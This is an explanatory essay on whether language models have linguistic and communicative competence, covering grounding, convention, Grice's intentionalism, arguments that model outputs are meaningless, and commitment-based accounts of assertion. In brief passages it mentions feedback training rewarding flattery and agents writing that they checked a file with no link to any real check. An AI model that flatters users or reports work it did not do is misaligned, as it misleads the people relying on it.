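# Linguistic Competence in Artificial Agents and Their Capacity to Cooperate with Humans

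## What linguistic competence, communication and common ground are

Linguistic competence is the knowledge and skill that let someone speak and understand a language. For most of its history the term applied only to people, but language models have raised the question of whether it applies to machines too. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer people. Companies now sell these models as assistants and as agents, which are programs that act on somebody's behalf. Users mostly assume that the model understands what they say and means what it replies. People can safely assume this about a human colleague without thinking about it, but justifying the assumption for a machine requires distinguishing several abilities that nearly always occur together in people.

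In 2023, someone asked a language model for restaurants on the Tokyo waterfront, and it listed restaurants in San Francisco. Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, teach the case to students as a typical failure, taking it from a paper by Wilcock and Jokinen on ChatGPT. Today's models would probably get this request right, but the case still shows that an answer can be in faultless English and be no help to someone looking for a restaurant in Tokyo.

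### Formal, functional and communicative competence

The usual terms for such failures come from *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). Formal competence is command of the rules and regularities of a language. For example, English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and they say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the noun nearest the verb is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and social understanding, none of which are specific to language. The San Francisco list shows formal but not functional competence.

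Mahowald and colleagues place the meanings of words, and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence, under formal competence, and general knowledge of the things words stand for under functional competence. One of their examples shows how close the two can be. The models they reviewed treated the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English, but models could still have trouble concluding that the semantics was better when they were then told that the syntax was better.

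In their scheme, social understanding is part of functional competence, alongside arithmetic and geography. For cooperation, it deserves its own name. Communicative competence is the ability to convey meaning to a partner, understand what the partner means, and notice and repair misunderstandings. The San Francisco list may have come from a lack of facts about Tokyo or from a failure to understand which waterfront the person meant. The next minute of conversation would provide more evidence than the list alone, since a partner who has only misheard drops San Francisco at the first objection and starts again.

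This rests on an older distinction between sentence meaning, which is what the words mean in the language, and speaker meaning, which is what someone means by uttering them on a particular occasion. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a person hammering nails into an expensive coffee table while someone else yells "What are you doing?!?". "Hammering nails" would answer the literal question, but the speaker wants to know why the person is doing it and wants them to stop. Or suppose the person in Tokyo had asked whether there was anywhere to eat on the waterfront and been told "Yes, several places". The reply is grammatical and true, but the person wanted names. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speaker meaning consists in an intention that the speaker wants the audience to recognise.

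### How training produces a language model

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers build these systems in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes text and code, often trillions of words, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. After enough training, a model given "To be or not to" assigns most of its probability to "be". The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on sample prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its replies that favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

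The objective used to train a model does not fully describe what the model does, and posttraining changes the objective anyway. People often infer that a model cannot reason or understand because it only predicts tokens, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. But signs of understanding in a model's text don't show that it understands, either. Pretraining rewards text that resembles what a person would have written next, and people's writing is full of such signs, so a model can learn to produce them whether or not it understands.

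Researchers can also test a model at many points during training to see when each competence develops. The common test of form is BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo 2, a model with openly available training checkpoints. The model passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, which test whether a reader can keep track of a character who believes something untrue. It reached the grammar threshold first even though that threshold was much higher. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) similarly found that well-formed prose appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens, without a matching jump in scores on school mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

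*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the small model Pythia-1.4b had an accuracy of 0.824 on grammar and 0.757 on a mix of functional tests. Because the two sets of questions are quite different, the gap of 0.067 means little without human scores on both, and the paper acknowledges that it has no human ceiling.

None of these models is near the current frontier. Mahowald and colleagues judged functional competence patchy in the systems they knew, but by 2026 Millière and Buckner reported that leading models match or beat people on benchmarks of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics. The gap in reasoning and knowledge has therefore narrowed a great deal. Good grammar is still poor evidence of other abilities, because models learn it so early in training.

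In people, formal and functional competence seem to use separate machinery. Mahowald and colleagues point to patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language but may still play chess, do sums and handle complicated social situations. Some neuroscientists dispute that the separation is so clean. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five models. A circuit is a small part of the network, generally no more than 5% of it, that can do a task while the researchers disable everything else. Circuits for grammar tasks shared little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also shared little with each other. A division did appear when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task, as grammar circuits did better on other grammar tasks than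 on functional ones. The terms "formal" and "functional" can therefore safely describe two kinds of task, but it is doubtful that they describe two parts of a model.

### Common ground

Communicative competence involves a partner, and it works only if the two partners already share a good deal. Philosophers and linguists call what they share common ground. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from a simpler notion, common belief. A proposition φ is common belief in a group when everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on without end. With Eφ for "everyone in the group believes φ", that is:

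Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and so on.

Stalnaker then loosens the definition, because people often talk on the basis of things they do not believe. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he understands whom she means and does not correct her. Stalnaker calls this acceptance. It means treating something as true for some reason, whether or not that reason is belief. So φ is common ground when everyone accepts φ for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on.

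Common ground belongs to the group, and its members can have different opinions about what it contains. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice looks at the baby daughter in Bob's arms and asks, "How old is he?" Bob can correct her explicitly, or he can just say that she is ten months old and let Alice infer the correction. Either reply quickly restores agreement. Differences that nobody notices are more serious, and Stalnaker's logic allows for them. When something is common belief, it is also common belief that it is, but when something is not common belief, it need not be common belief that it is not. Alice may think that something is shared while Bob does not, and each may assume that the other agrees about whether it is shared.

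The endless series "everyone believes that everyone believes" starts to matter when two people have to act together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon, and points out that it is not enough for each of them to expect the meeting. If Ken sends a text at eleven moving the meeting to the Tate, and Maggy reads it, both know the new plan. But Ken does not know that she has read it, and if he fears that she has not, he will go to the museum to find her while she goes to the Tate. A reply from Maggy would help Ken, but she cannot be sure that it arrived, and so she cannot be sure where he will go. However many messages they exchange, whoever sent the last one cannot be sure that it arrived.

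How much the doubt should trouble Ken depends on what is at stake. Suppose meeting Maggy is worth 1 to him in either place, waiting alone at the museum is worth 0, and waiting alone at the Tate is worth −c because the trip is long. Let p be his probability that she has read the text and will act on it. Going to the Tate is then worth p − c(1 − p), and going to the museum is worth 1 − p. The Tate is better when p > (1 + c)/(2 + c), a threshold that rises from 0.5 when c = 0 to 0.9 when c = 8.

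In practice, people don't do this calculation or check an infinite list of beliefs. Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall argued in a 1981 paper on definite reference that people rely on a shortcut they called copresence. If two people attend to the same thing together and are aware of each other doing so, they can treat it as mutually known without checking each further level of belief. Stalnaker's example is two people sitting together when the lights go out. People can also treat something as mutually known if they heard it in the same conversation or, less strictly, if they belong to the same community. A phone call would have been enough to give Ken and Maggy mutual knowledge.

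### Conversational grounding

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the work people do to maintain common ground as they talk. (In AI, the word often refers instead to linking words to perception.) In a recorded exchange that they discuss, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She responds "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan divide this exchange into a presentation phase, in which Alan offers his words, and an acceptance phase, in which Barbara gives evidence that she has understood them. Although Alan has already uttered the question, he has not succeeded in asking Barbara anything until the acceptance phase is complete.

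Understanding is never perfect, so the partners need a stopping point. According to Clark and Brennan, they aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion therefore depends on the purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, but it would be absurd to repeat back a piece of gossip in the same way. Ken's threshold expresses the same principle arithmetically, since he should want more evidence when a mismatch would do more harm. Jokinen and Traum accordingly treat grounding as a matter of degree. On their scale, material that the partner has repeated back ranks above material that has drawn only an "okay", which ranks above material met with silence.

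Clark and Brennan argue that this process can end because some evidence of understanding needs no separate acceptance. Otherwise, each "okay" might seem to need an "okay" of its own, since it is itself an utterance. Continued attention is one such kind of evidence, and a relevant next turn is another. When Barbara answers the question, she shows that she understood it, and the conversation has already moved on.

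Clark and Brennan also expect people to ground in whatever way takes the least joint effort, which varies with the medium. Across a table, a nod takes almost no effort. In typed conversation, an "okay" takes a turn and is hard to time, and neither party can see the other look puzzled. When somebody types to an assistant, nearly all the evidence of understanding therefore has to come from a relevant next turn. Clark and Brennan rate this as ordinarily excellent evidence, presumably because people can rarely give a fitting answer without having understood the question. But a model is trained almost entirely to produce fitting continuations, so how far the same evidence holds for it is an empirical question. Researchers study this mainly with reference games, where one partner describes an item so that the other can pick it out.

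### Convention and signalling

All of this assumes that the partners share a language. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of what that involves in *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, situations in which each person wants to do whatever fits what the others do and more than one arrangement would work. The stock example is driving, where it doesn't matter whether people keep left or right as long as they all keep to the same side. A convention is, roughly, a regularity in how people act in such a situation, where nearly everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform given that they do. A different regularity would have worked about as well, and all of this is common knowledge among them.

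Lewis applied the idea to language through signalling games, and one of his examples was the lantern signal to Paul Revere. In the simplest version, the British will come by land or by sea, with equal probability. The sexton of the church can see which, and he hangs one lantern or two. Revere sees only the lanterns, and he sends the militia to the road or to the shore. Each man gets a payoff of 1 if the militia goes to the right place and 0 if it does not. The table gives the average payoff for each combination of the sexton's and Revere's habits.

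| | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land | Revere ignores the lanterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sexton always hangs the same number | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two of the pairings are perfect, and they are equally good. A single lantern means land only because these two men use it that way and count on each other to do so. Lewis also used this idea to answer an old problem, that people could hardly have agreed on the meanings of their first words without already having words. People can settle on one of the perfect pairings through habit and precedent, without any agreement.

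The zeros are more instructive about the risk of fluent partners. They occur when the two men hold opposite conventions. If the British come by land, the sexton hangs one lantern, Revere reads it as sea, and the militia marches to the shore. If the British come by sea, the militia marches to the road. Each man follows a workable code without error, but together they are wrong every time. Revere would be right half the time if he ignored the lanterns and guessed. If he follows the signal, he is right with probability q, where q is the probability that the two share a code. Following the signal is therefore better than guessing only if q is greater than ½.

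A model that has learned English from human text shares the meanings of most words with its users, but it may not share their smaller, local conventions. For example, "clean up" can correctly mean either tidying or deleting. A user who asks an agent to clean up a folder may want it tidied, while the agent usually responds to that request by deleting.

### Agent communication languages and ELIZA

Before language models, engineers who wanted programs to cooperate could avoid the whole question by writing the conventions down. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the two best-known results, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA-ACL). Every message in them carries a label for the speech act it performs, that is, for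 what the sender does in sending it: inform, request, agree, propose. FIPA published its library of these acts in 2002. For a sender i, a receiver j and a proposition φ, it defines "inform" like this:

⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
Feasibility precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
Rational effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. Agent i may inform j of φ only if i believes φ and does not believe that j already has a view on it. By informing j, i intends j to come to believe φ. If i believes that j already has a view, the library provides two other acts, "confirm" and "disconfirm". Under a general rule, any agent that observes such a message should believe that the sender intends its effect.

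Competence meant following the specification. An agent that sent "inform" without believing φ had broken the rules of the system, and nobody needed to ask whether it understood what informing was, because its programmers did. Kibble argues in *Communication Breakdown?* that these definitions could not be fully enforced. A sender cannot inspect the receiver's beliefs beforehand to check the precondition, or afterwards to see whether the message took effect. The rules constrain only the sender, so the receiver can believe what it likes. FIPA warned developers that working from these definitions without a fixed interaction protocol was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". Much of the coordination must therefore have come from scripts that specified which message could follow which. Some later designers abandoned private beliefs and defined messages by the public commitments they create.

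Agents built on language models have no such definitions. Milkowski and Weninger note that these agents generate open-ended language instead of predefined acts. When such an agent writes that it has checked a file, no specification links that sentence to any state of the agent or to an actual check.

ELIZA shows the opposite arrangement, in which all the understanding came from the user. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT in the mid-1960s. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged it by rule, so that "It seems that you hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" His best-known script played a psychotherapist, a role he chose deliberately. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has some purpose and does not conclude that the therapist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA had no purposes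 and knew nothing about boats, but people confided in it anyway. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

The habit of reading understanding into a program's output is now called the ELIZA effect. Mahowald and colleagues treat it as one case of a wider fallacy, the belief that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. The habit is hard to drop because the inference is usually sound between people. With older chatbots, it was easy to test. Kibble quotes Mitsuku, the most successful entrant in a 2016 chatbot competition. A judge told it about a cat that got stuck climbing into a box because "it" was too big, and asked what was too big. Mitsuku replied "Well at least they tried their best" and added a dictionary-style definition of "large", which was enough to show that it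 hadn't understood the question. Current models answer such questions easily, so a user needs a harder test to find out how much of the understanding he is supplying himself.

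## The view that speaking requires an intention to communicate

Some philosophers hold that producing words counts as speaking only if whoever produces them intends to communicate something by them, a view known as intentionalism. They also think that language models have no such intentions, so they conclude that the models do not speak, however good their text is. In their view, users of today's chatbots supply all the understanding in the conversation, as ELIZA's users did.

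### Grice's definition of speaker meaning

The view goes back to Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, who began by separating two senses of the verb "mean". If spots on a patient mean measles, then the patient has measles. But if three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, the conductor may still have made a mistake, and there may be seats. Grice called what the bell has nonnatural meaning. Language has it too, since people can say things that are false. He explained it through the intentions of the person who produces the sign. On his account, someone means that p by an utterance (which can also be a gesture or a drawing) if he produces it intending:

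1. that an audience come to believe p;
2. that the audience recognise that he intends this;
3. that this recognition help to bring about the belief.

Suppose a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. He satisfies clause 1, but he has not told the detective anything. He does not satisfy clause 2, because his plan would fail if the detective worked out why the handkerchief was there.

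Clause 3 separates telling people something from openly letting them find out. If the man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, he may be open about his purpose, but the photograph would have made Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, Mr X learns about his wife only if he takes the drawing as an attempt to inform him. If he thinks the man is doodling, the communication fails.

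Grice extended the definition to requests by replacing the belief with some other response. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but only the wave means anything, because it works by showing the driver what the policeman wants. Grice added that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises a particular grunt as an attempt to make him blush. The grunt means nothing, because the man cannot control his blushing.

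This account fits cooperation well. When Barbara responded to Alan's question with "have a car?", she was checking what he wanted to know. Alan had something specific in mind, so he could confirm whether she had understood him. If a chatbot intends nothing, then on this account it means nothing by its words, and its reply to a user who asks what it meant cannot explain what it meant.

### The argument that model outputs mean nothing

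If language models have no communicative intentions, it follows directly from Grice's definition that they have no speaker meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the stronger conclusion that their sentences do not even have a literal meaning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and any string of them could have infinitely many interpretations.
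2. A string has one of these interpretations as its meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, together with suitable beliefs about what the words mean and how others will take them.
3. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
4. So the strings that language models produce have no meaning.

The best case for premise 2 is an example in which a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to take it the other way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think intention is enough by itself,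 however. In British English, "There is something in the boot" can mean that something is in the trunk of a car, but Sita cannot use it that way in Toronto, where she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her.

These cases show that intentions can choose between meanings that a language already supplies. Premise 2 goes further and makes all meaning depend on the intentions of the particular producer. Suppose the wind blows out one of the sexton's two lanterns, so that Revere sees only one. The sexton did not mean that the British were coming by land, but Revere is misled because one lantern still means land in their code. The code depends on the two men having had intentions about lanterns, but it does not seem to need a new intention behind every signal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that a producer has to latch on to a particular set of conventions before those conventions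 apply to what it produces. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, disagree and hold that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning without any intention on its part.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case for premise 3 on how models work. The program that splits text into tokens chooses them by frequency, not meaning. The word "bat" gets the same number, and so the same vector (a list of numbers), whether the writer meant the animal or the sports equipment. The network operates only on these vectors. Engineers use the same kind of network on images and proteins, so nothing in it marks its data as language. Training teaches it which tokens go together, so if it had any implicit beliefs, they would be about tokens.

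They contrast this with somebody asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. She thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and says so because she believes it. She could have worded it differently, but every wording she would consider expresses the same belief. A model picks each token partly at random, so it may contradict itself when asked the same question twice.

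The point about "bat" holds for the vector that goes into the network, but later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about baseball. The step from "it was trained to predict tokens" to "its beliefs could only be about tokens" looks like what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The blogger anotherpanacea adds in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of neurons firing would not mention intentions either, yet people have them. Premise 3 may still be true, but a description of tokens and training cannot establish it. That would take evidence about what a model's internal states represent and how they affect what it writes.

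### Deference and conceptual role

Some philosophers accept that models may lack communicative intentions but think their words can have meaning in another way. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a word can refer to something because of its history. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. She has never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it. She is still talking about Peano, because the name came to her from people who use it for him. Models also get the names they use from people, so on this view those names could refer in the same way.

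Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who learns a name from others must intend to use it for the person they use it for. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he is not deferring to anyone, and his use of the name refers to the aardvark. They add that a general intention to speak like everyone else would not settle which kind of bat a speaker means.

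They also consider a proposal by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that requires no attitudes, on which a system's word can denote the main causal source of the information that training associated with it. They object to this proposal because, if a famous boxer turned out to be the main source for "Muhammad", a model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a serious problem if the model treats every Muhammad alike, but much less serious if the surrounding words distinguish them.

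Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, also rejects the appeal to history, but for a different reason. He asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Whenever people used the word in the presence of H2O, they were also in the presence of oxygen, so the word's history connects it to both. Saying that ordinary speakers defer to chemists doesn't obviously help, because chemists use "water" loosely when they want a warm bath for a reaction and strictly when they study isotopes. Something would still have to explain which of these uses everyone else defers to.

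Ostertag's conclusion is narrower than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. He accepts that if models can have intentions to refer, or if reference does not require deference, then nothing in principle stops their words from referring. He doubts either condition holds but does not claim to have ruled them out. His oxygen problem also arises for people, so how much it counts against models depends on what solves it for people and whether models could have that too.

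Another proposal is that words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. For example, anyone who means "and" by a word tends to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". If a model follows the same pattern, perhaps it also means "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical AND-gate follows this pattern too, since its output is on only when both inputs are on. They say the pattern amounts to conjunction only if the inputs stand for statements that can be true or false, and they have already argued that a model's sentences do not. This reply blocks the proposal if their main argument works, but it doesn't independently support that argument. They also concentrate on logical words. The role of "bat", with its links to wings, caves and insects, is much richer than that of "and", although a critic could still say that links between words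 do not settle what the words are about.

### Why the outputs seem meaningful and useful

Anyone who thinks that model outputs are meaningless has to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling in the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." The ant has not asserted anything, but someone named Sita who sees the trail will probably still read it as if a competent English speaker had written it. If pressed, she would agree that it means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that people assign through this kind of pretence "ersatz meaning."

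They think the pretence is often useful. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. She takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the other reading would make the answer irrelevant and obviously false, and so she learns something true. If she had picked the other reading, she would have learned nothing, but strictly speaking she would not have misunderstood the chatbot, because it didn't mean anything by its answer.

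This explains how the user chooses a reading, but not why that reading is so often true. Ants would almost never leave marks that correctly answer questions about mammals, while chatbots usually answer such questions correctly, presumably because models learned from text whose writers meant something and were often right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what she wrote. They deny that a model preserves meaning in this way, since it responds only to statistical properties that tend to correlate with meaning. But those properties must track the facts fairly closely, or the pretence would not be useful.

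In *Meaning by Courtesy*, Ostertag is more worried about the pretence. Readers normally assume that a writer is acting in good faith and that the claims in a text are consistent. He argues that this assumption is misplaced for generated text, and that readers who keep making it will miss falsehoods and contradictions. He was criticising the use of models to write scientific papers, where a plausible error can do more harm than in an answer to a question about bats.

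### The octopus and the Chinese room

Two older thought experiments often come up in this debate. They support different conclusions, and neither conclusion is quite the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller introduced the octopus thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but over time it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts B off and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk well, and when A reports having built a coconut catapult, vague praise is a plausible reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks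 are, so it cannot help.

The octopus example is meant to show that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between these forms and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus only ever receives the forms. Bender and Koller allow that a machine might learn meaning from data that connects words to something else.

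Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied with nonsense. Today's models give sensible advice about bears. That doesn't refute the argument, because these models have read a great deal of such advice, while the octopus had read only the small talk of two islanders. But a failure to help in an emergency no longer distinguishes a system that has learned only form from one that has learned meaning. The argument now depends mostly on defining meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, and on the claim that text carries too little information about that intent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish their own argument from this one. They point out that people can use the name "Aristotle" competently without any causal contact with Aristotle, and say that their case for intentions holds even for speakers who refer by deferring to others.

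In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the shapes and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of them. Since the man is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. This argument, known as the Chinese room, is about computation rather than learning, so it applies regardless of where the rules came from.

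The man in the room also does not meet Grice's definition. He has intentions, but he cannot intend his readers to believe the content of his answers, because he does not know what the answers mean.

The best-known objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can reply that memorising the rules creates a second understanding in him that he cannot access, so the two sides tend to end up relying on conflicting intuitions. Even if Searle is right, his argument does not show that a machine cannot think. He regarded the brain as a machine, but he thought it understands because of its causal powers rather than any program it runs.

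### Whether people meet the demand

If speaking required intentions that young children cannot have, then young children could not speak. Infants start to point things out to others at around their first birthday, and most three-year-olds talk fluently. Most children do not pass standard false-belief tests until about age four. Some experiments that measure where infants look suggest that children can follow other people's beliefs much earlier, but attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results.

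Read literally, Grice's clauses require more than these tests do. The speaker must intend the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends the hearer to believe something, which involves four nested mental states. The difficulty is worse if children learn to think about minds partly by talking to people, because they would then need that ability before they could start acquiring it.

Some defenders of language models conclude that Grice's account is empirically untenable as a description of human competence. They add that once people give it up and compare human and machine architectures fairly, no good reason remains to think that models lack communicative intentions. The first claim is more convincing than the second. A one-year-old who keeps pointing at a toy until her father looks at it may have no thoughts about his beliefs, but she clearly wants something from him. The developmental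 evidence suggests that Grice's demand, taken literally, is too strong, but not that a speaker needs no aim involving the audience.

Intentionalists respond by requiring less of speakers. Grice denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he did not think that a speaker needs a conscious plan. Some developmental researchers argue that simple acts, such as a child catching her mother's eye before she points, can have the structure he described without nested reasoning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish explicit attitudes, which consist of concepts and which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which show only in behaviour. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to communicate that a bat is stuck in the window if she says so because she thinks it is.

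Appealing to implicit intentions deals with the case of children, but it also lowers the standard for machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. Nobody can tell without empirical research whether a language model has such a connection between a representation of what a sentence says and the choice to produce it. A version of Grice's view demanding enough to exclude models easily also excludes toddlers, and weakening it to admit toddlers leaves the question about models open.

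Other critics deny that intentions are needed. Perez Leon (2024), in *Do Language Models Communicate?*, argues that intent is often absent or unreliable when people communicate, and that understanding means finding the best interpretation. An intentionalist can answer that people also interpret spots and photographs, and that if all of this counts as communication, no difference remains between being told something and finding it out. That difference matters in practice because people can ask a speaker what he meant.

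Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, imagines a community, the As, who think in what seems to be eighteenth-century English but have no communicative intentions and no concept of them. He claims that they still have a language. If he is right, language does not depend on communicative intentions. This does little to show that models have language, however, because the As have thoughts and attitudes about meaning, which sceptics deny that models have. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests a compromise in which communicative intentions are one way for words to get meaning, but models' words do not get meaning that way.

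### Images, tools and feedback training

The octopus had only text, but developers now train many models on images as well, and agents can run programs and see the results. Bender and Koller's argument does not directly apply to such systems, since it was about learners that see only form. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that models have no information about the things words refer to because their training data is purely textual. This reason no longer holds for models trained on images. Their argument from vectors is less affected, because images also become tokens before the network processes them.

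Searle's argument also covers systems that take in more than text. He considered a robot with a camera and replied that the camera's signals would just be more symbols for the man in the room to match. Contact with the world is also not the same as an intention to communicate, since a security camera has that contact without intending to tell anyone anything.

Feedback training comes closer to Grice's account. It uses human ratings to select outputs for their effect on an audience, which is at least similar to clause 1. Stone and Stojnić object that the ratings reflect the pooled preferences of crowd workers, not the state of mind of the person using the model. They add that giving the model retrieved documents or intermediate reasoning steps does not change this.

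Clause 3 raises a further problem, because flattery can earn a high rating without the rater recognising any intention behind it, and may well earn a lower one if the rater does recognise it. Flattery is in this respect more like the handkerchief than the drawing. Ratings therefore don't particularly favour a model that achieves its effects in the way Grice's definition requires. But a model could still have acquired something like a communicative intention, for instance by learning to predict the writing of people who had such intentions.

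## The view that a speaker must answer for what it says

Other philosophers think that being a speaker means having to answer for what one says. On this view, to assert something is to take on a commitment. The speaker must give reasons if challenged, withdraw the claim if it turns out to be wrong, and accept blame if she should not have made it. This avoids the difficulty about toddlers and nested intentions, because people can see whether someone stands by a claim without knowing what she intended. Language models raise a different difficulty, because they readily produce reasons and apologies, but it is not clear that anything is at stake for them.

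### Commitments and entitlements

The best-known version of the view comes from Robert Brandom, who described conversation in *Making It Explicit* (1994) as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Each participant keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. Suppose Maggy tells Ken, "The museum is open until five today." The score changes in several ways:

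- Maggy is committed to the claim and to what follows from it, for instance that the museum will be open at four.
- She cannot also claim that the museum closed at noon unless she takes the first claim back.
- She owes Ken a reason if he asks for one. She might say that she checked the museum's website this morning.
- If her reason is good, she is entitled to the claim and can use it to support others, such as that they have time for lunch first.
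- Ken can repeat the claim to a friend and, if the friend doubts it, refer him to Maggy.

A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. If Maggy was guessing, Ken can still blame her when he finds the doors locked at four. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* sets a stricter standard, on which a speaker's commitment to the truth is an obligation to ensure that what she says is true. Brandom also uses the score to explain meaning. Knowing what a sentence means is, roughly, knowing what it commits a speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out.

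Chatbots can do many of the things involved in answering for a claim. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that chatbots defend their claims, explain them, mostly avoid contradicting them a moment later, and retract them when a user shows that they are unsupported. Chatbots also seem to switch between asserting, asking and pretending. People worry about a false sentence in a chatbot's answer, but not about the same sentence in a short story they asked for. If behaving in these ways were enough to answer for a claim, a chatbot could assert that the museum is open until five.

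### Interests and sanctions

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models cannot yet perform speech acts, because using language is nearly always a way of acting, and acting requires intentions. He thinks that only a being with purposes of its own, as an organism has, can form intentions, while a model's purposes come from the people who build and use it. But the origin of a model's purposes cannot alone show that they are not its own, since people get many of theirs from evolution and upbringing. The more serious problem is that nothing seems to go well or badly for a model.

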